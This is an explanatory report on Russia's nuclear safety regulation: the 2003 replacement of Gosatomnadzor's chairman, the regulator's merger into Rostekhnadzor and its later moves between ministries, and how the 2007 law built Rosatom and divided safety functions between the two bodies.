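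Gosatomnadzor also criticised physical protection at nuclear sites, meaning the guards, fences and alarms that keep out thieves and saboteurs. In February 2004, eight months after Vishnevsky's departure, the news agency Interfax reported that Gosatomnadzor had found protection at nuclear power stations unsatisfactory. Gosatomnadzor counted 324 violations in 256 inspections in 2002 and 175 in 299 inspections in 2003. These were evidently security inspections, since it made 2,647 inspections of all kinds at the stations in 2002. Violations per inspection fell from about 1.3 to 0.6, either because security improved or because inspectors became more lenient. Under its new chairman, though, Gosatomnadzor was still willing to publish an unfavourable finding.

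### The change of chairman

According to Digges (2003), writing for Bellona, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov signed order 838 on 23 June 2003, which retired Vishnevsky because he had reached the legal retirement age of 60. Vishnevsky did not receive the order until 27 June, and his staff learned of it on 30 June. Order 839 appointed Andrei Malyshev in his place. Malyshev, aged 44, was the deputy minister at Minatom responsible for building power stations, and had earlier run Atomstroiproekt, a company that built them abroad. He took over on 2 July.

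One of Malyshev's first decisions was to let the oldest reactor at the Kola power station, whose design life had ended on 29 June, run for another five years. Environmental groups had campaigned against this, and the timing looked bad. But the decision continued the policy of the agency under Vishnevsky, which had extended the lives of two reactors at Novovoronezh, and its staff must have done most of the work on Kola before Malyshev arrived.

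Critics had low expectations of Malyshev. Vladimir Chuprov of Greenpeace said that Minatom had removed "the last barrier to uncontrolled nuclear expansion in Russia", according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Watchdog Chief's Vow*. Nobody had yet imported fuel under the 2001 law, and Alexander Nikitin of Bellona said that the first applications to do so would test Malyshev's commitment to safety.

In his first interview as chairman, Malyshev replied that even while at the ministry he had believed the safety regulator "should be independent", and added, "That's the way it is today." He argued that his years in design and construction had given him the expertise for the job. He said he would judge each import project against the criteria in the law, and complained that environmentalists objected to imports in general without saying what was wrong with a particular project. Judging projects against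 legal criteria was a reasonable description of a regulator's work, but his reply did not answer the objection that he would now be judging projects he had helped to run.

*Malyshev Makes his First Public Statement Amid Mixed Reviews From his Colleagues* (Digges, 2003) reports that members of Malyshev's staff who gave their names said everything was normal. But some who asked for anonymity called the new chairman almost unapproachable, and one refused to discuss him for fear of losing his own job.

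### Age or policy

The official explanation has some support. Vishnevsky was 60, the retirement age set by law, and the order cited it. Andrei Kislov, who headed the regulator's fuel cycle department and was close to Vishnevsky, told Digges that everything had been lawful. Kislov still worked there and had reason to be careful, but nobody has shown that the order broke the retirement rules.

But the government often let officials stay past retirement age. Mikhail Ryzhov headed Minatom's international department until he was 68, and Dmitriev, Vishnevsky's first deputy, was still in his post at 63. A bill to raise the retirement age to 65 had passed its first reading, and Vishnevsky's colleagues said he was counting on another five years. The Moscow Times reported that most observers expected an extension. Vishnevsky's age does not explain why the government chose to remove him, though it allowed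 the government to do so without giving another reason.

From the start, the liberal party Yabloko attributed Vishnevsky's replacement to policy disputes. In *The last professional resigns from management of the nuclear power sector* (2003), it cited his opposition to the imports, his resistance to draft laws that would have weakened safety rules, and the Mayak licence. The dispute over Mayak fits the timing best, because he had kept his job for two years after losing the argument about imports. An unnamed Kremlin source told Digges that Kasyanov had drafted a letter during the Mayak shutdown about Vishnevsky's "unsuitability for the post". If genuine, the letter would almost settle why he was replaced, but the only evidence for it is one anonymous source speaking to an organisation that had campaigned against the imports. Asked about Mayak, Kislov said only that he did not think it had played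 "a decisive role".

There is even less evidence about who arranged the removal. The newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* blamed Alexander Rumyantsev, Adamov's successor as minister, who it said had promised Vishnevsky an extension. Another of Digges's sources blamed the president's staff, who had tired of hearing Vishnevsky say abroad that Russia had no independent nuclear regulation. Kasyanov signed the order while Putin was out of the country. Yabloko took this as a sign that Putin might not have known about it, while other officials thought he had left to avoid the blame. His absence does not show which explanation is right.

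The public facts suggest that the government refused the chairman an extension for policy reasons and used his age as the legal grounds. It had granted extensions to officials at Minatom but denied one to a troublesome regulator, and it chose his successor from the ministry he had fought. If age had been its only concern, it could have found a younger specialist inside the agency or at a research institute. These facts do not prove that Minatom wrote the order or that Mayak was the cause.

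In April 2005 prosecutors were pursuing Vishnevsky for theft through abuse of office. Bellona (2005) reported that they accused him of failing to return $1.6 million from a contractor to the state budget after he left the agency. His lawyer said he had receipts showing that the money went back to the regulator's account for transfer to the budget. A Moscow court declined to dismiss the case on 6 April. Searches found no verdict or later dismissal, so the charge remains unproven and is not evidence about his removal two years earlier.

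### What became of the import plan

*Russian Import of Spent Nuclear Fuel in 2001-2003*, a study by Slivyak and Nikoulina (2004) for the environmental group Ecodefense, found that Minatom had signed no new import contracts since Putin approved the import laws. At the end of 2002 Rumyantsev admitted that the ministry would hardly earn $20 billion, and one of his deputies thought imports unlikely for several years. By then two deputy ministers who had promoted the plan, Bulat Nigmatulin and Valentin Ivanov, had lost their posts.

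The main obstacle was the United States, which had supplied about 80 per cent of the world's non-Russian fuel and could veto its transfer to another country. It would consider allowing transfers to Russia only if Russia ended its sensitive nuclear cooperation with Iran, where Minatom was building a reactor. Even then it wanted the fuel stored, not reprocessed, because reprocessing separates plutonium that can be used in weapons.

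Minatom turned instead to leasing Russian-made fuel to foreign stations and taking it back after use. Spent fuel from Soviet-built stations in Ukraine and Bulgaria continued to arrive as it had before the laws changed, with seven shipments in 2002. The remaining trade was close to what Vishnevsky had proposed to parliament in April 2001.

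## The merger into Rostekhnadzor in 2004

Andrei Malyshev had been chairman of Gosatomnadzor for eight months when President Putin began to reorganise the whole federal executive. Over the next six years the nuclear regulator changed its place in government four times. Law 170-FZ permitted these changes because it required an independent regulator but did not name one.

| Date of change | Whom the regulator answered to | Who wrote nuclear safety rules |
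|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2004 | Ministry of Industry and Energy | The ministry |
| 20 May 2004 | The government directly | Rostekhnadzor, under a decree of 30 July |
| May 2008 | Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology | The ministry |
| 2010 | The government directly | Rostekhnadzor |

### Ministries, services and agencies

Dmitry Kozak, who had just managed Putin's re-election campaign, had a few weeks to redesign the executive and cut waste and duplication. *The 2004 Russian Government Reforms* (Chuen, 2008), written in July 2004, reports his principle that ministries would set strategy and draft laws, services would monitor, and agencies would provide what the state offers to the public.

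Putin enacted the design on 9 March 2004 in Edict 314. According to Garant's *Monitoring of the Federal Legislation dated 10.03.2004* (2004), the edict allowed only ministries to adopt normative acts, the general rules that bind everyone in a field. Services and agencies could issue individual acts, such as a decision about one plant. Ministries could not inspect or enforce unless the president made an exception, and agencies, which managed state property, could not supervise at all.

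There is a reasonable case for separating rule-making, inspection and management. An inspectorate that writes its own rules can widen its own powers, and whoever manages a state factory should not also inspect it. But writing a rule on how to test a reactor weld draws on the same engineering knowledge as inspecting the weld, so a ministry without nuclear engineers would have to get its drafts from the regulator or from the industry.

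Nothing suggests that Kozak designed the scheme with Gosatomnadzor in mind. The edict dissolved 13 ministries and 11 other bodies and created 42 new ones. Zanko's *Анализ изменений системы и структуры федеральных органов исполнительной власти (2004–2016 гг.)* (an analysis of changes in the federal executive) describes how the edict also abolished whole categories of agency, including the "federal supervisions" to which Gosatomnadzor belonged.

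### Both bodies under one ministry

Edict 314 turned Minatom into the Federal Atomic Energy Agency and Gosatomnadzor into the Federal Nuclear Supervision Service, and put both under the Ministry of Industry and Energy. In April, the Russian government's Decree 179 made the ministry responsible for policy and general rules on the use of atomic energy, and its Decree 164 left the atomic agency to manage state property, provide state services and apply the law.

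Under Decree 192, the regulator kept its licensing and inspection work, along with SEC NRS, the centre that reviewed licence applications. But it could now issue only individual acts, and it had to base them on the ministry's acts as well as on the law. One minister was therefore responsible for the growth of the nuclear industry, the rules on its safety and the inspectors who applied them. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the effective separation that the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires. Chuen reports that in late March the regulators did not know how independent they would be.

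Minatom also lost its status as a ministry and, for the first time, answered to another ministry's minister. Chuen saw some promise in this, because that ministry might have supervised the industry more closely than anyone had supervised Minatom. The arrangement lasted only ten weeks, which was too short to show whether it would.

### The edict of 20 May

The atomic and space agencies complained that their lower status would make international cooperation difficult. Critics also noted that Edict 314 had placed several inspectorates under the ministries they were supposed to oversee. On 20 May Putin signed Edict 649, which removed both agencies from the Ministry of Industry and Energy and made them report directly to the government. It also removed the nuclear regulator from the ministry, but merged it with the services for industrial and environmental supervision to form Rostekhnadzor.

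It is not clear that concern for nuclear safety drove the merger. Putin's stated reason was "to reduce administration barriers" (Dalton 2004, *Malyshev Appointed Acting Head Of New Russian Regulatory Body*), which concerns the convenience of the firms under inspection. Russian commentators saw the influence of the prime minister, Mikhail Fradkov, who gained direct control of more government bodies. The inspectorates for natural resources and for cultural heritage stayed under their ministries, which critics often called the worst offenders in those fields.

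The merger had a Soviet precedent. According to the chronology in Rostekhnadzor's *History*, the Soviet government created a joint inspectorate for industry and nuclear power in June 1989. The Russian republic set up its own industrial inspectorate in September 1990. There is a practical case for a combined service, since a nuclear power station has boilers, high-voltage equipment and sometimes a dam, and one service can inspect them all.

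### What the new service could do

The merged service waited ten weeks for a statute, and until then the nuclear inspectors worked under the old rules. In late June Nils Diaz, the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, came to Moscow for a conference of nuclear regulators, partly to learn about the situation. He told *Nezavisimaya Gazeta* that Russia needed to divide responsibilities clearly between the atomic agency and the regulator.

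On 30 July the government issued the statute as Decree 401, which repealed the April decree and Gosatomnadzor's 2002 statute. It placed Rostekhnadzor directly under the government, named it as Russia's regulatory body under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and let it submit draft laws. Most importantly, it authorised the service to adopt "independently" both federal norms and rules on the use of atomic energy and the requirements for licence applicants' documents. This departed from Kozak's design, in which a service could not make general rules, and restored the power the regulator had lost in March.

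The decree again excluded nuclear weapons and military reactors, so the merger did not restore the oversight that Gosatomnadzor had lost in the 1990s. It also gave Rostekhnadzor a duty related to the spent fuel dispute. The agency had to check that fuel imported for temporary storage and reprocessing, and the products of reprocessing, went back to the supplier country on time where a treaty required it.

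### Staff and attention

In April the government had capped the separate nuclear service at 155 people in Moscow and 1,214 in the regions, or 1,369 in all. Bellona (2004) noted that these staff had to oversee 213 nuclear sites and 454 places where nuclear materials were stored, which is about two people for each. The caps for Rostekhnadzor were 405 in Moscow and 12,714 in the regions, so nuclear staff would have made up about a tenth of the new service if every nuclear post survived. By one count, Rostekhnadzor had roughly 1,500 nuclear staff out of 11,000 in 2009, or nearly 14 per cent.

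The comparison is rough, because the 2004 figures are ceilings on posts and the 2009 figure counts staff. Still, it shows no sign that the nuclear inspectorate lost many people in the merger. Its staff was about as large as before and had probably grown as a share of the service.

Gosatomnadzor's chairman had dealt only with nuclear safety, but Rostekhnadzor's leadership had to divide its attention among many industries. Decree 401 lists 25 kinds of activity that Rostekhnadzor licensed, only seven of which are nuclear. The others include running chemical plants, producing oil and gas, operating gas and heating networks, storing explosives and handling hazardous waste. In February 2006 the government added the supervision of building work. The separate nuclear service could have three deputy heads and seven directorates, while Rostekhnadzor could have five deputy heads and 15 directorates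 for all its work.

Coal mines and gas pipes kill people far more often than reactors do, so an official responsible for all three will tend to focus mostly on mines and gas. In August 2006 Rostekhnadzor chose 23 December as its professional holiday, the anniversary of the day in 1719 when Peter the Great approved the founding of a college to oversee mining.

However, a service of 13,000 people may be better able to resist pressure from the rest of government than one of 1,400. Its head could also leave nuclear questions to a specialist deputy, and a good deputy with enough independence might regulate as well as the chairman of a separate nuclear regulator. But the deputy would need the head's support in any dispute with the atomic agency, and the head would have many other disputes to consider.

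### The heads of the service

Rostekhnadzor's first leader came from the nuclear side of the merger. Fradkov appointed Malyshev deputy head of the new service on 1 July 2004 and acting head the next day. Chuen thought Malyshev's appointment would ensure that nuclear oversight got enough attention during the transition, though it also meant that a former deputy minister of Minatom still ran the industry's regulator.

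His successor, Konstantin Pulikovsky, had no such background. He was an army general who had commanded Russian troops in Chechnya in 1996 and then served as Putin's envoy to the Far East. He was less likely than Malyshev to favour old colleagues in the industry, but he depended on others to tell him whether a safety analysis was sound. In September 2007 he said he expected a draft law on nuclear and radiation safety by the end of the year and its adoption before an IAEA inspection due in 2009. RIA Novosti's *Russia hopes to adopt nuclear safety law by 2009* (2007) described his agency as Russia's "industrial safety regulator". That December, Putin signed a different nuclear law, which created Rosatom.

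### Statute 316 and the balance with the atomic agency

The Federal Atomic Energy Agency received its statute, Statute 316 of 28 June 2004, while the regulator was still waiting for its own. Chuen compared it with Minatom's 1997 statute and concluded that it appeared to strengthen the agency and weaken the regulator.

She based this on several changes. The agency regained the right to submit bills to the government, which it had lost in March along with its status as a ministry. It could also issue regulations on its own across a wide range of its work, including the accounting of nuclear materials and permits to transport them. The 1997 statute had made safety and security Minatom's chief task, but the new statute gave them less emphasis and omitted the duty to consider industrial and environmental safety when choosing sites for new plants.

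A clause on the division of functions worried Chuen most. The old statute had required Minatom to supply information about its enterprises to the nuclear regulator, other regulators and the public, and to provide material for environmental reviews. Under the new statute, the agency could issue regulations setting the limits of federal bodies' functions in environmental impact assessment and in the approval of early project documents. She inferred that the agency would help decide how much power Rostekhnadzor had over nuclear installations, and might take powers away from it "as the agency sees fit".

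She saw some benefit in the statute. It let the agency make rules for cooperation between its own guards and the Interior Ministry's troops. Previously, Minatom had been responsible for protecting its sites but could not direct the other forces that guarded them.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, takes a calmer view of the reform. NTI's *Federal Service for Environmental, Technological, and Nuclear Oversight (Rostekhnadzor)* states that the restructuring did not change the nuclear oversight mandate in Law 170-FZ and only gave the service additional fields to oversee. This is correct as a description of the law, and the regulator kept its licensing and inspection powers through the merger. But the mandate had also stayed the same in March, when the regulator lost its rule-making power and came under the industry's ministry. The unchanged mandate is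 therefore weak evidence that nothing important had happened.

The better answer to Chuen's argument is Decree 401, which the government issued after she wrote. Rostekhnadzor could adopt nuclear safety rules itself and reported directly to the government, so it did not need the atomic agency's permission to regulate. Some of the agency's new powers were also less new than they looked, since Law 170-FZ had always treated accounting for nuclear materials as a management task. The agency kept the accounts and Rostekhnadzor supervised them. Chuen's point about environmental reviews and early project documents is stronger, because a regulator will find it harder to object to a project if it becomes involved late.

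The May edict improved on the March arrangement because the regulator no longer shared a minister with the nuclear industry and could soon write its own rules again. It had much the same nuclear powers as Gosatomnadzor had before 2004, but its chief no longer worked only on nuclear oversight.

### Under the environment ministry and out again

In May 2008 the regulator again came under a ministry, the Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology. The move restored Kozak's division of labour, in which the ministry wrote the rules and the service supervised. It was less awkward than the arrangement of March 2004, because this ministry did not promote nuclear power. But the timing was bad, because Rosatom, only months old, was expanding its construction programme at home, and NTI describes widespread concern that oversight had lost authority and independence.

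The regulator's own staff shared the concern. In a leaked American embassy cable, published in *Cablegate* by the New Zealand news site Scoop, Rostekhnadzor officials said they believed they had lost the mandate to develop nuclear regulations and take enforcement action, and the personnel to do their job. They admitted that the ministry had not interfered so far and that they had not tested the limits of their authority. They planned to wait for the first case in which "disaster strikes" to demonstrate the damage. This is an alarming plan for a safety regulator, though it may have reflected office bitterness more than policy.

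The cable also describes a late June memo from Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Kislyak to Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov. Kislyak wrote that Russia had "no established independent governmental body" for regulation in this field, and the embassy believed the ministry knew that Russia was not meeting its commitments under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Foreign Ministry normally defends Russia's record abroad, so such an admission carries weight. But the account is second-hand. An embassy employee saw the memo, and whoever showed it to the employee may have wanted foreign governments to complain.

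Foreign reviewers were less critical. The IAEA (2009) noted that Russia had a comprehensive framework of nuclear regulation and regulatory bodies, and described the May 2008 structure as part of the state's policy for assuring nuclear safety. However, inspectors can still depend on a minister under a comprehensive framework.

The government gave way after two years and reversed the transfer in June 2010. Later that year Rostekhnadzor was again directly under the government, with the power to write nuclear safety rules. When IAEA reviewers returned in November 2013, Alexei Ferapontov was acting head of the service. The review team's leader, Ramzi Jammal of Canada's nuclear regulator, said that Rostekhnadzor "has become an effective independent regulator", according to energyland.info. The words "has become" suggest that he did not think it had always been one.

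## How the 2007 law built Rosatom

The 2004 reforms had lowered the standing of the nuclear industry as well as its regulator. Nikitin (2007), writing for Bellona, ranked the Federal Atomic Energy Agency near the bottom of the federal executive, beside the agencies for tourism and sport. Unlike Minatom's ministers, the agency's head did not sit in the cabinet. World Nuclear News' *Putin ratifies law on formation of Rosatom* described the agency as "handicapped" by its low status.

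The industry's assets were also divided among different kinds of organisation. Some of Minatom's former organisations had become joint-stock companies, and others were unitary enterprises, which run state property without owning it. Regional bodies and private businesses held other assets. The state budget funded the weapons plants, while the power stations and fuel makers could earn their own income.

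### Kiriyenko's case and the objections to it

Sergei Kiriyenko, an outsider to the industry who had been prime minister for five months in 1998, took over the agency at the end of 2005. According to Nikitin, Kiriyenko announced on his first day that he wanted to restore the glory of Minsredmash, the secretive Soviet ministry that had run everything nuclear. He also said that he wanted "a normal market" inside Russia, with as many participants as possible, and that abroad Rosatom would be one competitor among several. Restoring Minsredmash was hard to reconcile with a domestic market, since a single owner of the power stations, the fuel plants and the reactor builder leaves little room for competition.

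His case was stronger for exports. A country buying its first nuclear power station needs a reactor, decades of fuel, trained operators and usually a loan. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), published by the Warsaw research centre OSW, attributes Rosatom's strong position largely to its ability to supply all of these as a single organisation with state finance. Western competitors have to assemble consortia, which is slower and more complicated.

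The government began bringing the civil nuclear companies together before it created the corporation. In April 2007 Putin ordered a restructuring of the industry, which produced a holding company called Atomenergoprom. The State Duma passed Law 317-FZ, the law creating Rosatom, on 13 November. The upper house approved it ten days later, and Putin signed it on 1 December.

Nikitin published his objections three days after the upper house voted. He thought the state corporation was a halfway stage towards privatisation, because the state would hand over its property and the corporation could then sell it. His prediction has so far been wrong. Almost nineteen years later, Rosatom is still a state corporation, and it has been buying companies.

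The profitable businesses went into Atomenergoprom, while a separate division for safety and science received the spent fuel, radioactive waste and contaminated sites. Nikitin objected that taxpayers would therefore pay for the industry's past liabilities, while Atomenergoprom started without them. He welcomed the law's new fund for dismantling old reactors but expected it to stay empty for years. He also objected to the corporation's power to classify information and to its new powers of state safety control, which the agency had lacked.

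### Who owns and who appoints

Law 317-FZ, as parliament adopted it in 2007, made Rosatom the owner of its property, whereas a ministry only manages what belongs to the state. The state gave Rosatom its shares in Atomenergoprom and in other companies on lists approved by the president, along with the old agency's Moscow buildings. Until Rosatom could absorb or convert the unitary enterprises, it exercised the owner's rights over them on the state's behalf, and could appoint their directors and take a share of their profits.

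The state kept some protection for these assets. Certain nuclear materials can belong only to the federation, so Rosatom manages the national stock without owning it. Rosatom also needs the government's consent to sell any property on a list that the government draws up. Only a federal law can abolish the corporation, and its property would then return to the state. Nikitin's fear of quiet sales still had some basis, because sales of unlisted property need the supervisory board's approval only above a value that the board itself sets.

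The president appoints and dismisses the director general, on the prime minister's proposal. He also appoints the nine-member supervisory board, which consists of the director general and eight representatives of the president and the government. The director general may not chair it. These rules separate the board from the management, but all its members come from the executive unless the president appoints an outsider as one of his representatives.

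Kiriyenko was Rosatom's first director general. In October 2016, Putin made him first deputy head of the presidential administration, and Alexei Likhachev, a former deputy economy minister, succeeded him at Rosatom (World Nuclear News, *Russian law increases Rosatom's political authority*, 2017). Kiriyenko now chairs Rosatom's supervisory board and keeps his post in the president's office. In *Rosatom 2025*, an assessment for Bellona, Nikitin and Gorchakov (2026) attribute much of the corporation's political influence to such ties. They also find that the presidential administration and the government have become more involved in its decisions during the war in Ukraine, especially on foreign contracts. Rostekhnadzor has no comparable representative in the president's office.

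### How public and commercial money meet

Rosatom may earn a profit only to serve the purposes set out in its law, and must spend the profit on those purposes. Its long-term programme draws on commercial income, budget subsidies, payments for defence work, further contributions of state capital and money from special reserve funds. The government approves the programme, and the supervisory board approves a financial plan covering at least three years. The state may also guarantee Rosatom's debts.

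Operators of the most dangerous nuclear sites pay into four reserve funds. One covers safety and emergency services, another covers physical protection and the accounting of nuclear materials, a third covers decommissioning and spent fuel, and a fourth covers modernisation and investment. Rosatom must account for this money separately and keep the decommissioning fund at the central bank. However, the supervisory board, which is responsible for the corporation's growth, sets the rules for spending all four funds and appoints the commission that checks the spending.

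Rosatom is exempt from several controls that apply to other organisations. It cannot be declared bankrupt under the general insolvency law, so its creditors cannot threaten it with bankruptcy as they could an ordinary company. It is also exempt from parts of the law under which officials check on non-commercial organisations. Its supervisory board decides how much of the annual report to publish. Article 3 of the 2007 law forbids federal, regional and local authorities to interfere in Rosatom's pursuit of its statutory aims, unless federal law provides for it.

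That exception to Article 3 allows Rostekhnadzor to inspect a reactor or refuse a licence, because the safety regulator acts under a federal law, Law 170-FZ. Nikitin's description of interference as practically impossible therefore went too far. The Accounts Chamber, the state's auditor, may also examine Rosatom. An outside firm must audit Rosatom's accounts every year, and anyone affected by its regulations may challenge them in court. But a governor or minister worried about a project has few ways to act without a specific legal power.

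### The working parts

Rosatom designs and builds nuclear power stations through its own engineering companies. In January 2026 Likhachev said it was building 20 units in Russia at nine sites. Nikitin and Gorchakov found active construction of new units only at Leningrad, Kursk and Seversk. The other projects were still in planning, surveys or public consultations. At Seversk, Rosatom is building a reactor cooled by molten lead, which it hopes to start in 2028. Nikitin and Gorchakov quote a book by experienced Russian nuclear specialists who call the design "dangerous, premature, excessively expensive".

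Rosatom's subsidiary Rosenergoatom runs the civil power stations. At the end of 2025 Russia had 33 working units, including those on a floating power station in the Arctic, and they supplied about 19 per cent of its electricity. Rosenergoatom holds the operating licences, so it deals with Rostekhnadzor at each station. Rosatom sets its investment plans.

Rosatom mines uranium in Russia and Kazakhstan and enriches it by raising the share of the isotope that reactors use as fuel. One subsidiary, TVEL, makes fuel, and another, TENEX, sells enrichment abroad. Rosatom's *Global Leader in 10 Years* claimed 36 per cent of the world market for enrichment and 17 per cent of the market for fuel. According to OSW, in 2024 Rosatom's subsidiaries supplied about 15 per cent of the enriched uranium delivered to the European Union and a fifth of American demand. OSW thinks this dependence helped shield Rosatom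 from EU sanctions.

By the end of 2025 Rosatom had agreements to build 22 reactors in Turkey, Egypt, India, China, Bangladesh, Iran and Hungary. It claims almost 90 per cent of the export market. OSW compares this with the 60 to 70 reactors under construction worldwide, but that total includes reactors countries are building for themselves, so both figures could be right.

State credit helps Rosatom win many of these contracts. Russia agreed to finance about 85 per cent of the first four units at Kudankulam in India, and is lending about half the value of the next two. China pays for its own reactors. In Turkey Rosatom uses a model called build-own-operate, under which it pays for the Akkuyu station, keeps control of the company that owns it, and will run it for its whole working life. Rosatom wants other customers to accept this model, but so far only Turkey has.

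**Weapons.** Law 317-FZ also lets Rosatom develop, test, make and dismantle nuclear warheads. Rosatom and the Defence Ministry must keep the arsenal at the level Russia's deterrence policy requires and report to the president on the weapons complex every year. The law makes Rosatom the sole contractor for the state's defence orders in its field. In January 2026 Likhachev told the prime minister that Rosatom had fulfilled all its nuclear and non-nuclear defence orders for 2025, according to Kommersant's *Глава «Росатома» отчитался о полном выполнении гособоронзаказа в 2025 году* (the head of Rosatom reports full delivery of the 2025 defence order). Rosatom's management therefore has to satisfy the armed forces as well as electricity users and foreign customers.

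### Ships, ports and closed cities

In November 2010, Parliament widened the corporation's purposes through Law 305-FZ, which added the organisations that operate nuclear-powered ships. Rosatom now runs eight nuclear icebreakers and administers the Northern Sea Route along Russia's Arctic coast. It manages traffic, develops ports and tries to attract more cargo, so it has a promotional role at sea as well.

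Late in 2023 Rosatom took over management of the shipping company FESCO after a presidential decree transferred the assets. On 1 January 2026 a Rosatom company became the single sea operator for supplies to remote northern settlements. Nikitin and Gorchakov write that Rosatom's role in the Arctic extends well beyond nuclear energy, into minerals, logistics and naval policy. Rosatom also runs the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in occupied Ukraine.

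Law 317-FZ gave Rosatom the agency's powers in the closed cities, effective from the decision to abolish the agency. Outsiders need permission to enter these cities. In December 2017 the upper house approved amendments that let Rosatom issue building permits there for nuclear facilities and other construction connected with a city's purpose. The amendments also made Rosatom responsible for the cities' social and economic development. Rosatom may now be the developer of a new plant, the issuer of its building permit and the main employer of the residents who object to it.

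The same amendments let the supervisory board approve the development and financing of nuclear power projects in Russia. Rosatom could then proceed after the first approval instead of returning to parliament at each stage. World Nuclear News noted that this would save time and money but did not change the licensing of operation and safety. Rosatom already needed no Russian agency's approval to build or finance stations abroad.

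### Its size today

Nikitin counted about 130 enterprises in the corporation in 2007. Likhachev reported around 460 in 2024 and more than 580 in May 2025. Nikitin and Gorchakov could identify only about 20 companies that joined during four years of war, and found no complete public list. Some of the increase may come from a change in how Rosatom counts its enterprises.

Most of the financial figures come from Rosatom itself and cover only the "open part" of its business, which evidently leaves out classified work. In a television interview in January 2026, Likhachev put foreign revenue for 2025 at $16.5 billion (Bellona, 2026). The Russian news site www1.ru (2026), citing the corporation's newspaper, later gave $17.2 billion, 5.2 per cent above plan. Interfax's *Rosatom foreign order portfolio exceeds $200 bln* (2025) reports that an executive put export revenue for 2024 at over $18 billion.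 If foreign revenue and export revenue measure the same thing, Rosatom's sales abroad fell in 2025 even though they exceeded the plan.

In summer 2026 Nuclear Engineering International reported revised figures for total revenue and investment from Likhachev's address to headquarters staff.

| Measure | Figure | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Working units in Russia, end of 2025 | 33 at 11 stations | Nikitin and Gorchakov, citing Rosatom's operating company |
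| Nuclear electricity in Russia, 2025 | About 218 billion kWh | Nikitin and Gorchakov |
| Reactors contracted abroad, end of 2025 | 22 in seven countries | OSW |
| Foreign orders, 2025 | $206 billion | Rosatom, in www1.ru |
| Foreign revenue, 2025 | $17.2 billion | Rosatom, in www1.ru |
| Total open revenue, 2025 | 3.33 trillion roubles | Rosatom, in Nuclear Engineering International |
| Investment programme for 2025 | 1.66 trillion roubles | Rosatom, in Kommersant |
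| Investment programme, mid-2026 | Over 900 billion roubles | Rosatom, in Nuclear Engineering International |
| Russian units "underway", mid-2026 | 18 at nine sites | Rosatom, in Nuclear Engineering International |
| New Russian units planned by 2042 | 38, almost 30 GW | Rosatom, in Kommersant |

The foreign orders equal about twelve years of foreign revenue at the 2025 rate. But OSW found in January 2026 that Rosatom had signed no binding contract for a new foreign venture in five years. Work abroad may therefore shrink in the 2030s unless plans in Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and elsewhere become firm orders.

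### Pressure on schedules and costs

An export contract creates a deadline that politicians on both sides care about. Under the build-own-operate model it also ties up Rosatom's own money, because the Akkuyu plant in Turkey earns nothing until it sells electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom hopes for four foreign unit start-ups in 2026*, the German company Siemens refused to supply equipment for Akkuyu and sanctions pressure froze $2 billion of investment. Likhachev promised to "do everything" to bring nuclear power to Turkey in 2026. Akkuyu is also the model for contracts Rosatom hopes to sign elsewhere, so further delay could lose it those contracts as well as income from the plant.

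Some of Rosatom's export projects have run late, though OSW finds that sanctions have disrupted those in China and India least. The first unit at Akkuyu in Turkey slipped from 2023 to 2026. The Paks II project in Hungary is more than a decade behind schedule, and in May 2022 a Finnish customer cancelled a reactor, blaming Russian delays and the war's risks to supplies. These delays show that Rosatom can miss a promised date when money, parts or permits are lacking, but not what happens when only a safety question is holding up a finished reactor. Abroad, the host country's regulator decides whether a reactor can start, as Likhachev acknowledged about the first unit in Bangladesh. Bangladesh and Turkey are each preparing to start their first nuclear power station.

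To meet its steep domestic target of 38 units in 17 years, Rosatom would have to finish more than two a year. In 2025 it connected one large unit to the grid, at Kursk on 31 December. The date suggests that somebody wanted the unit to count towards that year's results, though there is no direct evidence of this. Rosatom did not announce the reactor's first chain reaction, a milestone it normally celebrates. Nikitin and Gorchakov think this may be because the station is close to the Ukrainian border.

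Late construction has most clearly affected old reactors. Rosatom has obtained five-year extensions for two units at Leningrad and one at Smolensk, all RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl. Nikitin and Gorchakov attribute the policy mainly to delays in building replacements. An extension may be technically sound, but if Rostekhnadzor refused one, the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts before a new unit was ready.

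Likhachev told his staff that Rosatom would cut costs by 5 per cent in 2026 and by more than 10 per cent by 2028, compared with 2025. He wanted productivity to rise by 12 per cent a year and revenue to reach 4 trillion roubles in 2028. Rosatom had already dropped or postponed some projects, favouring those that would bring the most profit and revenue by 2030 without affecting its tasks for the government. If the two investment figures in the table cover the same spending, investment would fall by almost half.

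He also expected Russia's reactors to produce well over the state's target of 214 billion kWh for 2026, partly through "a reduction in repairs". The reactors had produced about 218 billion kWh the year before, so the target did not require this reduction. Operators everywhere try to shorten repair shutdowns. Better planning can do this safely, but a station can also save time by putting off necessary work, and the output figures would look the same in either case.

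## The safety functions that Rosatom holds

Rostekhnadzor licenses the operation of Russia's civil nuclear power stations, inspects them and penalises breaches, so the common claim that Rosatom regulates itself is wrong for these stations. The claim is close to the truth for warhead factories, which Rosatom both runs and licenses. Rosatom also approves the packages that anyone in Russia must use to ship nuclear material, which gives it power over other organisations as well as its own companies.

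The summary of *Federal Law No. 317-FZ on the State Atomic Energy Corporation Rosatom* (2007) in Ecolex, an online database of environmental law, lists "licensing" among Rosatom's powers but omits that the clause covers only defence work. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that Rosatom's licensing power extends beyond defence.

### How the two laws divide the work

Article 2 of Law 317-FZ made Rosatom the authorised body for managing atomic energy under Law 170-FZ, a role distinct from regulating its safety. It also gave Rosatom *normativno-pravovoe regulirovanie* in its field, which means issuing binding rules. The literal translation, "normative-legal regulation", makes it sound as if Rosatom had become the regulator. Article 4 requires Rosatom to develop the industry and to ensure nuclear and radiation safety, without ranking these aims.

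Article 23 of Law 170-FZ is more ambiguous. Its definition of safety regulation has named Rosatom since 2007, but the 2022 text lists writing rules, issuing licences, supervising and inspecting without dividing these tasks between Rosatom and the federal bodies.

The next three articles give the main regulatory powers to federal executive bodies, and Rosatom is not one. In Decree 280 of March 2013, the Government of the Russian Federation approved rules for civil licensing and left the licensing to Rostekhnadzor, within that service's staff limit.

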